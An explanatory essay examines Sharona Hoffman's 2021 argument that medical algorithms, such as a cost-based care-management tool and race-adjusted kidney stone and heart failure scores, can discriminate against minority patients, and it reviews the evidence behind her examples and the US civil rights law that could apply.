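# Sharona Hoffman's 2021 Hastings Center Report essay on AI-related discrimination in health care

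## What does the essay argue, and for whom was it written?

*The Emerging Hazard of AI-Related Health Care Discrimination* (2021) is a two-page essay by Sharona Hoffman, a professor of law and bioethics at Case Western Reserve University. It appeared in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal (volume 51, issue 1, pages 8-9). Hoffman argues that medical algorithms can put minority patients at a disadvantage, that this can violate United States civil rights law, and that the remedy has to be legal as well as technical. An algorithm here is any step-by-step computation that turns facts about a patient into an output such as a diagnosis or a risk score, whether it is a short formula that adds up points or software that learns from data.

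### The argument in outline

Hoffman begins with the potential of artificial intelligence (AI) to improve health outcomes. She and the computer scientist Andy Podgurski give the details in a long law review article, *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (2020). They describe software that analyzes tumor images, finds candidates for clinical trials and predicts which patients will do badly on a treatment. They also cite a survey by the consulting firm KPMG, in which 89 percent of health-care industry respondents believed that AI had already made care more efficient and 91 percent believed that it had improved patients' access. These are the opinions of business decision-makers, so they are weak evidence of how patients fared.

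The hazard is algorithmic discrimination, meaning worse treatment of a legally protected group that results from using an algorithm, whether or not anyone intended it. Hoffman's first example is an algorithm for choosing candidates for "high risk care management" programs, which give extra attention to very sick patients. It routinely failed to select members of racial minorities. She and Podgurski explain in the longer article that this happened because the algorithm used past spending as a proxy (an easily measured stand-in) for medical need. Her other examples are formulas with a race adjustment, a term that changes a patient's score according to recorded race. Two of these underestimated African Americans' risks of kidney stones and of death from heart failure. The developers deliberately included race in these formulas because their data suggested that it made the scores more accurate.

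Hoffman writes that algorithmic discrimination can violate two federal statutes when it "unjustifiably disadvantages underserved populations". Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which most hospitals and nursing homes receive through Medicare and Medicaid. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in covered health programs.

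Hoffman relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice is discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Hoffman and Podgurski therefore accept that a hospital may use an algorithm that consistently improves prognosis and the choice of treatment, even if doctors then decide differently for different groups. In the looser wording of their article's summary, an algorithm can break the law when it "exacerbates health disparities or perpetuates inequities". The essay's wording is closer to the test a court would apply.

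Hoffman wants private plaintiffs to be able to bring disparate impact claims in health-care cases, which courts have mostly not allowed. She also wants Congress to enact an Algorithmic Accountability Act. A bill of that name, first introduced in 2019, would have required companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias and other faults. Finally, she asks that fairness be a key element in designing, implementing, validating and using medical AI.

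### A litigator writing for bioethicists

The emphasis on disparate impact probably comes partly from Hoffman's career. From 1992 to 1998, Hoffman was a senior trial attorney in Houston for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. Disparate impact law is most developed in employment. A worker can challenge a diploma requirement that screens out more Black applicants than white ones and has no bearing on the job, without proving that the employer meant to exclude anyone. To a lawyer with that background, an algorithm that passes over Black patients looks like a similar case.

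Hoffman joined Case Western Reserve in 1999 and has taught both employment discrimination and health law there. Her doubts about race in medicine also long predate the essay. In 2005 she published *"Racially-Tailored" Medicine Unraveled*, whose points about genetic variation and stigma appear again in the 2020 article.

Most of Hoffman's readers this time were not lawyers. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969, describes itself as the world's first bioethics research institute. Its journal comes out six times a year, and its readers include physicians, nurses, scholars, administrators, social workers and health lawyers. Many of them work in the institutions that buy and use medical algorithms, though few will ever file a civil rights suit.

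In its current *Hastings Center Report Submission Guidelines*, the journal asks for essays of roughly 1,600 to 4,000 words that will interest a broad readership, discourages discursive notes and warns that authors may have to trim their citations. Hoffman's article with Podgurski in the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics* runs to 49 pages and 395 footnotes. The essay's two pages have room for a claim, a few examples, the names of the statutes and a list of demands, but not for the article's seven or so pages on the case law, where courts disagree about what Section 1557 permits, or its ten pages on how to build, test and monitor fairer software. Readers who doubt the legal claim have to check it in the longer article.

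Podgurski, who brought a second kind of expertise to that piece, is a professor of computer and data sciences at the same university and, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman and computer science's Andy Podgurski publish piece on discrimination* (2021), Hoffman's husband. Hoffman wrote the Hastings Center Report essay alone.

A third version, *Biased AI Can Be Bad for Your Health*, came out in March 2021 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Hoffman adds examples about women with heart disease and about missed appointments, and asks which score a doctor should use for a patient of mixed ancestry when a formula has one for African Americans and another for everybody else. Her 2019 work on physician burnout had also appeared as a long article in the same Yale journal, a two-page piece in the *Hastings Center Report* and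 a column in The Conversation.

### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples. Hoffman and Podgurski illustrate this with tumor scans. Scientists give the software many scans, each labeled as cancerous or not, and it finds patterns in the images that go with each label. Once the developers are satisfied with its performance, doctors can use it on unlabeled scans from new patients. Some algorithms train only once, while others keep adjusting as they operate, so the same patient data may later produce a different output. In both cases, the quality of the records limits the quality of the rules, and Hoffman and Podgurski describe three ways in which flawed records lead to biased results.

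Measurement error is the gap between a quantity and its recorded value. Patients who lack insurance or a regular doctor seldom seek care, and often do so at several places, so their records are scattered and incomplete. An algorithm that uses these records may fail to flag a disease that the patient has.

Selection bias arises when the people in the training data do not resemble the people on whom doctors will use the software. Winterlight Labs, a startup in Toronto, built a tool to detect Alzheimer's disease from short samples of speech, but it worked only for native English speakers of a particular Canadian dialect. The tool scored other people's pauses and mispronunciations as signs of cognitive decline.

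An algorithm trained on medical records can repeat past discrimination, creating a feedback loop. Women are less likely than men to receive cholesterol-lowering drugs and in-hospital procedures, although they are more likely to suffer from hypertension and heart failure. Their records list the treatment they had, usually with no sign that they should have had more. An algorithm that learns from those records will therefore probably recommend less intensive care for women. Hoffman and Podgurski cite a study of patients as evidence of the undertreatment, but their claim about algorithms is a prediction, since they name no working algorithm that has learned to repeat it.

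They add another problem, which has less to do with bad records. A learning algorithm may adopt a simple rule because it works well enough on the training data as a whole. "Most birds fly" is a useful rule, but it fails for ostriches. The smaller a group of patients is, the more easily such a rule can be wrong for them without much effect on the algorithm's overall score.

Hoffman's leading example in the essay fits none of these descriptions neatly. Unequal access to care does underlie the difference in spending between Black and white patients, much as in a feedback loop. But the care-management algorithm would have favored white patients even if the spending records had been complete, accurate and representative, because it treated cost as a measure of need. In *Is That AI Racist?*, a podcast episode from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law center, host Glenn Cohen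 uses the researchers' own term for this, label bias, and says it is harder to spot than a skewed sample. Hoffman also treats it separately in The Conversation, where she attributes it to "erroneous assumptions" instead of historical discrimination in the training data. A hospital that responded to the essay by collecting more diverse records would therefore not have fixed the algorithm with which Hoffman begins.

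### Fairness in ethics and in civil rights law

Hoffman and Podgurski admit that neither computer scientists nor philosophers have an agreed definition of fairness, and borrow one with three elements from a 2018 medical paper by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues. Equal outcomes means that the AI benefits the health of minority and majority patients equally, equal performance means that it is equally accurate for both, and equal allocation means that it distributes resources proportionately to all groups. "Minority" here covers everyone the civil rights laws aim to protect, including women, older people and people with disabilities. By this definition, the Alzheimer's tool fails on performance and the care-management algorithm fails on allocation.

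Hoffman and Podgurski do not expect any system to be fair in every sense at once, and they use an example from lending to explain why. Suppose a bank requires an income of $75,000 for a loan and white applicants earn more on average. If the bank treats applicants with the same income alike, it will approve a larger share of the white applicants. If it equalizes approval rates, it will approve some minority applicants with incomes at which it would reject white applicants. In this case, the bank cannot be fair both to individuals and between groups. They conclude that complete equality of outcomes, performance and allocation is likely impossible in medicine as well, and that the people who build and use AI may have to rank their goals. They offer no rule for the ranking.

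Hoffman argues mainly from civil rights law, which is a useful approach for a bioethics journal. During the 2010s, governments, universities and companies produced many lists of high-level principles for AI, often close to the existing principles of bioethics. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, an Australian survey study, gives a short history of this literature and concludes that abstract principles cannot be sufficient to settle ethical problems in practice. Unlike these lists, a statute backs the principle of justice with a duty on a particular hospital, a test for when unequal results are acceptable, and someone to enforce it. Good intentions are also no defense under disparate impact, which matters because nearly everyone in the field means well.

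The law protects only certain groups, and poor people are not one of them, which is a problem in the missed-appointments example. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, sold a tool that estimated how likely a patient was to miss an appointment, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The estimate relied heavily on earlier missed appointments, which are more common among people who struggle with transport, child care or time off work. When these patients did turn up, they were more likely to get a hurried visit. In The Conversation, Hoffman lists "economically disadvantaged people" among those whom AI discrimination can harm, and the essay's phrase "underserved populations" would include them. But a poor white patient in a double-booked slot has no claim under Title VI or Section 1557 on the basis of poverty.

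Equal allocation raises a similar problem. Hoffman and Podgurski worry that clinics in poor or rural areas may be unable to afford good AI, so their patients would miss the benefits. That would be unfair by Hoffman and Podgurski's own definition, but it is hard to see whom the patients could sue, since their clinic has no algorithm to challenge.

Civil rights law also offers little guidance on who should decide which AI systems to build. In 2020 the Hastings Center gave its prize for early-career essays to *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, in which Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim call for democratic oversight of AI by all members of society. Hoffman relies on plaintiffs and legislators, with help from developers and health-care providers. The two positions are compatible, but a lawsuit generally comes after the harm and doesn't give the wider public a say.

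Other health lawyers took up Hoffman's argument early, mostly through the Yale article. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) summarizes the proposals she and Podgurski make to Congress. On the Petrie-Flom Center podcast, Nicolas Terry, a law professor at Indiana University, introduced the subject by reading their summary of the problem almost word for word. Terry then went further than they do and blamed much of the problem on the health system itself, citing states that refuse to expand Medicaid, administrators who deny valid claims, and clinicians whose implicit biases affect treatment. In Terry's view, adding AI to such a system multiplies its existing problems.

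## Do her examples show that algorithms discriminate?

Hoffman's best evidence is the care-management algorithm. Companies usually keep such software secret, so outsiders can see that its results differ by race but have to guess why. In this case, a research team had the algorithm's input data, its scores and the patients' later health records.

### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured.

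Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the coming year. It did not use race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

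Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney disease.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues define bias in terms of calibration, which requires that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The algorithm roughly meets this standard if the outcome is cost but fails it if the outcome is illness, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic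 conditions.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of care a year for a White patient and $3,000 for a Black patient. Suppose also that the algorithm predicts every patient's cost exactly, and that a program accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| With three conditions | 10 (cost $12,000 each) | 25 (cost $9,000 each) |
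| With four conditions | 0 | 15 (cost $12,000 each) |
| Accepted | 10 | 15 |
| With three or more conditions, not accepted | 0 | 25 |

Everyone else has fewer than three conditions. The program accepts more Black patients than White ones, but it turns away 25 Black patients who are as sick as the White patients it accepts. If the same 25 places went to the patients with the most conditions, Black patients would get about 22 of them.

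The real figures have the same pattern, and they fit poorly with the statement in Hoffman's abstract that the algorithm "routinely failed to select racial minorities". Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9 percent of the sample. By these figures, about 4.5 percent of Black patients and 2.8 percent of White patients qualified automatically in a given year. The algorithm selected Black patients more often than White ones, but much less often than their health warranted. A reader of the abstract would probably not guess this, and it could matter in court, where a disparate impact claim often begins with a comparison of selection rates.

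"Racial minorities" also covers more groups than the main analysis, which compared only Black and White patients. "Routinely" has better support, because the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

Hoffman's explanation in The Conversation, that the algorithm went wrong because Black patients had low spending, needs a similar correction. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their spending was low only relative to how sick they were. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) makes the same mistake.

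To estimate how many more Black patients should have qualified, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but the simulation ranked patients by illnesses that a real algorithm would have had to predict.

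The retraining experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, in the same way but with different targets, and looked at the patients with the top 3 percent of scores from each. When the target was total cost, 14.1 percent of these patients were Black. The share rose to 21.0 percent for avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7 percent for the number of active chronic conditions. But the patients selected by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by total cost. The chronic-conditions algorithm would therefore have been less useful to an insurer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. With the manufacturer, the team also tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic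 conditions among Black patients by 84 percent.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, the share would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent. This is evidence against expecting a doctor's review to catch an algorithm's mistakes, at least when the doctor sees one patient at a time and has no reason to suspect the score.

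Hoffman and Podgurski add that health systems serving up to 200 million Americans were probably using flawed algorithms. The figure comes from an industry estimate of how many people tools of this general kind score each year. Many of those tools also predict cost, so the same bias is likely to be common, but Obermeyer and colleagues measured it in only one of them.

### Two formulas that add points for race

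Hoffman takes her other examples from Vyas and colleagues, three physicians who listed formulas with a race adjustment in fields from heart surgery to cancer care. The American Heart Association's heart failure score estimates the risk that a patient admitted with heart failure will die in the hospital. It uses blood pressure, age, heart rate, two blood tests and a history of lung disease, and adds 3 points on a 100-point scale if the patient is not Black. The STONE score for kidney stones is for emergency patients with pain in the side. Its 13 points depend on sex, how recently the pain began, nausea, blood in the urine and race, with 3 points for anyone who is not Black. According to Vyas and colleagues, the developers of both scores gave no reason why Black patients should be at lower risk.

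Three points matter much more on the shorter scale. Suppose two men, one Black and one not, both have pain that began three hours ago, traces of blood in their urine and no nausea. Each gets 2 points for being male, 3 for the recent onset and 3 for the blood, a total of 8. The man who is not Black then gets 3 more points for his race, which brings him to 11. In *Derivation and validation of a clinical prediction rule for uncomplicated ureteral stone*, Moore, Bomann and colleagues (2014) put scores of 6 to 9 in a moderate band and scores of 10 to 13 in a high one. When they tested the score on new patients, 51 percent of the moderate group and 89 percent of the high group had a stone.

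The other four items can add up to any total from 0 to 10, and for six of those eleven totals, the race points move a patient into a higher band. A Black woman can score at most 8, so she can never reach the high band.

The heart failure score is less sensitive to race. *ADHERE CART versus GWTG-HF*, a study of emergency patients with heart failure, uses bands in which 34 to 50 points means a risk of 1 to 5 percent and 51 to 57 points means a risk of more than 5 and up to 10 percent. If two patients have 49 points before race is counted, the Black patient stays in the lower band, while the other gets 3 more points and moves into the higher one. Only patients who start with 48, 49 or 50 points can move between these two bands because of race.

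### Lower risk or underestimated risk?

A score underestimates a group's risk if more members of the group fall ill or die than the score predicts. A lower score for Black patients does not prove that it underestimates their risk, since their risk may actually be lower. Hoffman nevertheless writes that the two scores "have underestimated" Black patients' risk, and in The Conversation she says more bluntly that the assumptions were wrong in both cases.

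Some evidence supports her kidney stone example, though race was one of the strongest predictors in the developers' original data. Moore, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Construction and performance of a clinical prediction rule for ureteral stone*, report that 58.8 percent of non-Black patients had a stone, and that their odds of having one were 6.1 times those of Black patients. This implies a rate of about 19 percent among Black patients. But the data came from two emergency departments in one area and included only about 110 Black patients. When other researchers tested the score elsewhere, the other four items still predicted stones and race did not. If race makes no difference at those hospitals, a score that gives Black patients 3 fewer points will underestimate their risk relative to everyone else's. One non-significant result doesn't prove that race makes no difference there, but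 it is more evidence than the developers had for applying their own finding nationwide.

The case is weaker for heart failure. Vyas and colleagues object that the association gave no rationale for the adjustment, but they do not compare predicted with actual deaths among Black patients, so it remains unclear whether the adjustment was accurate. Some evidence suggests that Black patients do have a lower risk of death. In *Race- and Ethnicity-Related Differences in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, a study of one common type of heart failure, 60 percent of Black patients and 48 percent of White patients were alive ten years after the condition first appeared in their records. Black patients still had a lower risk after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and other factors. The study measured survival over ten years rather than death in the hospital, so it does not show that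 the 3 points were accurate, but it makes it hard to say that the assumption behind them was simply wrong.

Hoffman also claims that race adjustments "divert resources away from minority patients". This is plausible for the heart failure score, because its developers hoped that doctors would treat high-risk patients more actively and spend less on low-risk ones. Vyas and colleagues mention a Boston hospital where Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than White patients to be admitted to the cardiology service, but they do not show that the score caused this difference.

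The kidney stone score was meant to spare patients with an obvious stone a computed tomography (CT) scan, which is expensive and exposes them to radiation. A low score suggests that something else may be causing the pain and that a scan is worthwhile. A doctor who used the score as intended would therefore be more likely to scan the Black man in the example. Vyas and colleagues fear that a doctor will instead see a low score and not look for a stone. Both are possible, and without data on how doctors use the score, Hoffman's claim about resources is a guess.

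### Should a formula include race at all?

Much of Hoffman's objection to race adjustment, which goes back to her 2005 article, doesn't depend on these numbers. Hoffman and Podgurski point out that studies usually rely on patients' self-reported race, but nearly 7 percent of American adults have a multiracial background and many of them identify with a single race. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic. A formula that predicts whether she can safely attempt a vaginal birth after a cesarean section has a deduction for each, and there is no guideline on whether to apply both.

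Differences that look racial may also have social causes, such as poverty or stress, which affect some Black patients but not others. Hoffman and Podgurski would prefer that researchers measure those causes directly. When the cause is genetic, a patient's race doesn't reliably show whether they carry the gene. Sickle cell anemia also affects people with ancestors from Greece, Sicily and the Arabian Peninsula, and it is uncommon among Black South Africans. Genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them.

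These points show that race is a crude predictor, but crude predictors can still improve a forecast. Doctors ask about smoking, for example, even though it harms some people far more than others. Vyas and colleagues have a stronger argument, which holds even if the adjustment is accurate. If Black patients do worse because of racism, building that difference into a formula means treating an injustice as a fact of nature. Vyas and colleagues would keep a race adjustment only if it had robust evidence and a plausible causal mechanism, and if using it would reduce inequities.

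The last of these conditions can conflict with accuracy. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which removing race from an equation for cancer recurrence made it less accurate and misstated the risk for minority patients. A formula without race fits a single rule to everyone, so if most of the patients in the data are White, the rule will mostly fit White patients. Hoffman and Podgurski acknowledge some of this. They note that the Framingham Heart Study established many of the accepted risk factors for heart disease by studying a mostly White town in Massachusetts, and that critics fault it for paying too little attention to other groups. They also describe research on images of prostate tumors, where a model built for African American patients may predict more accurately whose cancer will return.

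The best-known dispute is over estimates of kidney function, which doctors calculate from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Two standard equations multiplied the result by 1.16 or 1.21 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. Defenders of the adjustment warned that dropping it could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. A study that Hoffman and Podgurski cite in a footnote predicted that removing the adjustment would lead to more diagnoses of kidney disease among Black adults and better access to care, but also fewer eligible kidney donors and changes to drug treatment.

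Critics have largely succeeded in getting race removed from the formulas. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology found that a kidney equation without race performed about as well as the old ones. In 2024 the kidney stone score's developers replaced race with visible blood in the urine. Lead developer Christopher Moore says in an interview on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, that they were responding to a call to examine formulas that might create or perpetuate inequities.

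The new stone score is about as accurate overall as the old one, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.86 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the race term added very little. But only about one in ten patients in the original data was Black, so predictions could be worse for Black patients without changing the overall figure much.

The care-management algorithm never used race, so deleting race from all of a hospital's software would leave the best-documented bias in place. The problems in Hoffman's examples therefore need different fixes.

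### From simple formulas to language models

In The Conversation, Hoffman concedes that the heart failure and kidney stone scores are simple algorithms that are not necessarily part of any AI system. She says AI developers sometimes make similar assumptions, but gives no example. The care-management algorithm is therefore the only example in the essay that comes close to fitting the title.

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a better match. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. They presented each case in 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version gave no social or demographic information, and each of the others labeled the patient by traits such as race, income, housing or sexual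 orientation. The researchers compared the models' more than 1.7 million answers with doctors' judgments and with the models' own answers to the unlabeled version.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the doctors thought necessary. Since only the label in each case had changed, it must have caused the difference. No one can show this from ordinary hospital records. The study is limited because no real patient received the advice and developers have since released much stronger models.

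The results also differ from Hoffman's examples, in which Black patients miss out on care. In this experiment, the risk was often unnecessary care. The closest parallel to her account was that the models recommended CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and often suggested only basic tests, or none, for those with low or middle incomes.

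## Is a discriminatory medical algorithm illegal in the United States?

When Hoffman wrote her essay, a hospital could break federal law by using a biased algorithm even if nobody meant any harm, but only the government could enforce the law in most such cases. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped treating unintended racial effects as a violation of Title VI. Section 1557 still bars discrimination through medical algorithms, though it is unclear whether that includes unintended racial discrimination.

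### What a patient would have to prove

Patients who receive a wrong diagnosis can sue a doctor for malpractice or a vendor for a design defect, whether or not AI was involved. Hoffman and Podgurski turn to discrimination law because it is the most direct way to make a hospital correct or drop a biased algorithm.

Title VI and Section 1557 apply to organizations that receive federal money. Under Section 1557, these generally include hospitals, clinics, health insurers, state Medicaid agencies and doctors' practices. In 2020 Section 1557 did not cover some doctors, because HHS did not count payments from Medicare Part B, which pays for physicians' services, as federal financial assistance. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that a later HHS rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments. The duty not to discriminate falls on the hospital or practice that uses an algorithm, not on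 the company that sells it.

In the leading disparate impact case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified a disproportionate number of African Americans, and the company lost because it could not prove that either was related to doing the job well.

Under employment law, an employer can defend a practice that has a discriminatory effect by proving business necessity. A hospital making the same defense would have to show that its algorithm helps doctors make sound decisions. Employment law also lets a worker win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt.

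Plaintiffs can bring this kind of claim over an algorithm. Hoffman and Podgurski mention a class action against the insurer Allstate over a credit-scoring system that led Black and Hispanic customers to pay higher premiums than White ones. In another case, Hispanic men sued the US Air Force over a promotion system that involved an algorithm.

If patients could bring the same claim against a hospital that used the care-management algorithm, they would have to compare patients who were equally sick, because the algorithm selected Black patients more often than White ones overall. The hospital could reply that the algorithm predicted costs accurately, which would be a good answer if the program existed to save money but a poor one if it existed to help the sickest patients. The patients could then point to the retrained versions as a less discriminatory alternative.

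### Who could sue

Title VI's ban on unintended discriminatory effects came from regulations, not from the statute's text. In those regulations, HHS and other agencies told recipients of federal money not to use "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the regulations, though they can still sue over intentional discrimination.

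Patients alleging disparate impact therefore depended on HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate a complaint, seek a voluntary settlement and, if that fails, begin to cut off federal funds. Hoffman and Podgurski found no case in which the office had pursued a disparate impact claim about AI.

Section 1557 looked like a way around *Sandoval*. Congress provided that the "enforcement mechanisms" of four older civil rights laws, including Title VI, apply to violations of Section 1557. In 2015, two federal district courts disagreed about what this meant. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services*, a patient alleged that he received inferior care because he was a transgender man. The court held that Congress had created a new right to sue over discrimination in health care, independent of the older laws. On that reading, patients could also bring disparate impact claims.

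In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Gilead Sciences*, the plaintiff argued that Gilead's prices for hepatitis C drugs disproportionately disadvantaged racial minorities and low-income patients. The court held that Congress had imported Title VI's limits along with its enforcement mechanisms, so private plaintiffs could not bring disparate impact claims about race.

The *Gilead* reading fits the wording of the statute better, but it makes a patient's right to sue depend on the type of discrimination. This is how Hoffman and Podgurski found the case law in 2020:

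| Type of discrimination | Older law that governs enforcement | Could a patient sue for disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color or national origin | Title VI | No, according to *Gilead* |
| Sex | Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 | No, according to several district courts |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Probably not, though no one seems to have tried |
| Disability | Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Federal appeals courts disagreed |

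If an algorithm wrongly ranked an elderly Black woman with a disability as low risk, she might have a claim if the error came from her disability, but probably none if it came from her race, sex or age.

Under President Obama, HHS interpreted Section 1557 as allowing private disparate impact suits, but in June 2020, under President Trump, it issued a rule that tied each type of discrimination to the enforcement mechanisms of the corresponding older law. Hoffman and Podgurski concluded that the rule would stop almost all plaintiffs, and suggested that civil rights advocates urge the Biden administration to reverse it.

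HHS replaced the rule in 2024, but on this point the new regulation (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) only repeats the statute's list of older laws, so it does not settle the disagreement between the courts. HHS's opinion would also carry less weight now, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes.

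### Knowing about the bias and doing nothing

Patients can sue over intentional discrimination. A hospital that built an algorithm in order to undertreat minority patients would clearly be discriminating intentionally, but this is unlikely to happen. Hoffman and Podgurski consider a claim of deliberate indifference more realistic. Courts have held that a defendant can be liable for intentional discrimination if it actually knew of the discrimination, could have corrected it and did not.

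In *Sunderland v. Bethesda Hospital* (2017), a hospital kept using a malfunctioning video device to interpret for a deaf patient, even though the patient complained and asked for an alternative. A federal appeals court concluded that a jury could find deliberate indifference. Hoffman and Podgurski reason that a hospital could face a similar claim under Title VI or Section 1557 if it learned that its software kept minority patients out of a care-management program and did not change it.

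A difference between the two laws weakens the comparison. Disability law requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients, so the hospital in *Sunderland* was failing in a duty it already had. Title VI, as the Supreme Court reads it, permits practices with unintended racial effects. A hospital could therefore argue that it knew of a disparity but not of any discrimination. None of the cases that Hoffman and Podgurski cite for the doctrine involves an algorithm, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

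The doctrine also discourages hospitals from comparing their software's results by race. A hospital that never makes the comparison has no actual knowledge of a problem, but one that finds a problem in an audit and is slow to act has created evidence against itself.

### The right to sue that Hoffman proposes

Hoffman and Podgurski describe two ways Congress could give patients a private right of action for disparate impact, meaning a right to sue without waiting for a government agency.

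Congress could amend Title VI and the older laws on sex and age, as Congressman John Lewis and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed in the Civil Rights Act of 2008. Their bill, which did not pass, would have written a ban on disparate impact into the statutes and let individuals sue over it. Plaintiffs who won these cases could have recovered attorney's fees and costs and obtained equitable relief, such as a court order requiring a hospital to fix its algorithm, but not damages.

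Hoffman and Podgurski admit that amending Title VI would affect every federally funded program, most of which have nothing to do with health care. Congress could instead amend only Section 1557 to state plainly that patients can bring disparate impact claims.

Their main argument for private suits is that government enforcement depends on political priorities and scarce resources. The Office for Civil Rights has sometimes been effective. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it examined state plans for rationing hospital care, and according to HHS, six states revised theirs to prevent discrimination. But that was a national emergency, and the plans were public documents that advocates could read.

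Patients seldom know that an algorithm has affected their care, let alone that it treats a whole group worse. Researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to find the bias in the care-management algorithm. When HHS was drafting its 2024 rule, many commenters asked it to make hospitals tell patients about the algorithms they used, since patients would otherwise not know of a violation. HHS refused, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools. Without such disclosure, a right to sue would mostly help advocacy groups and patients who happened to read a study of the algorithm used in their care. The lack of damages would also give an individual little reason to spend years in court.

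### What HHS has required since 2024

Section 92.210 of the 2024 rule is the first HHS regulation under Section 1557 specifically about medical algorithms. It applies to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything, automated or not, that a health-care organization uses to support clinical decisions. The definition includes flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI, so it covers the kidney stone and heart failure scores in Hoffman's essay.

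The regulation, as published in the eCFR, bars organizations from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through these tools. Organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two duties on May 1, 2025.

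*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health-care organizations, describes the steps the office considers reasonable. A hospital can read the published research, ask vendors which inputs their products use, and keep a register of its tools. The office expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. Staff can reduce the risk of discrimination by auditing a tool's results or overriding its decisions.

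The letter uses the race-adjusted kidney equation as an example. A hospital that keeps the equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black do not get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if recorded as non-Black. A hospital can instead switch to the equation without race.

Hoffman's leading example fits the rule less well because the care-management algorithm did not use race, so race would not trigger the duty to identify it. DLA Piper notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers a large part of the problem with AI in health care. However, many risk scores use age or sex, which is enough to trigger the duty, and the wording on reducing the risk of discrimination is not limited to the trait that triggered it. A hospital may therefore have to check a score for racial bias because the score includes the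 patient's age. The general ban on discrimination applies in any case, but it does not specify where a hospital should look for bias.

The rule also doesn't cover tools for billing, staffing and patient scheduling, unless they affect clinical decisions. It probably wouldn't cover Epic's tool for predicting missed appointments.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

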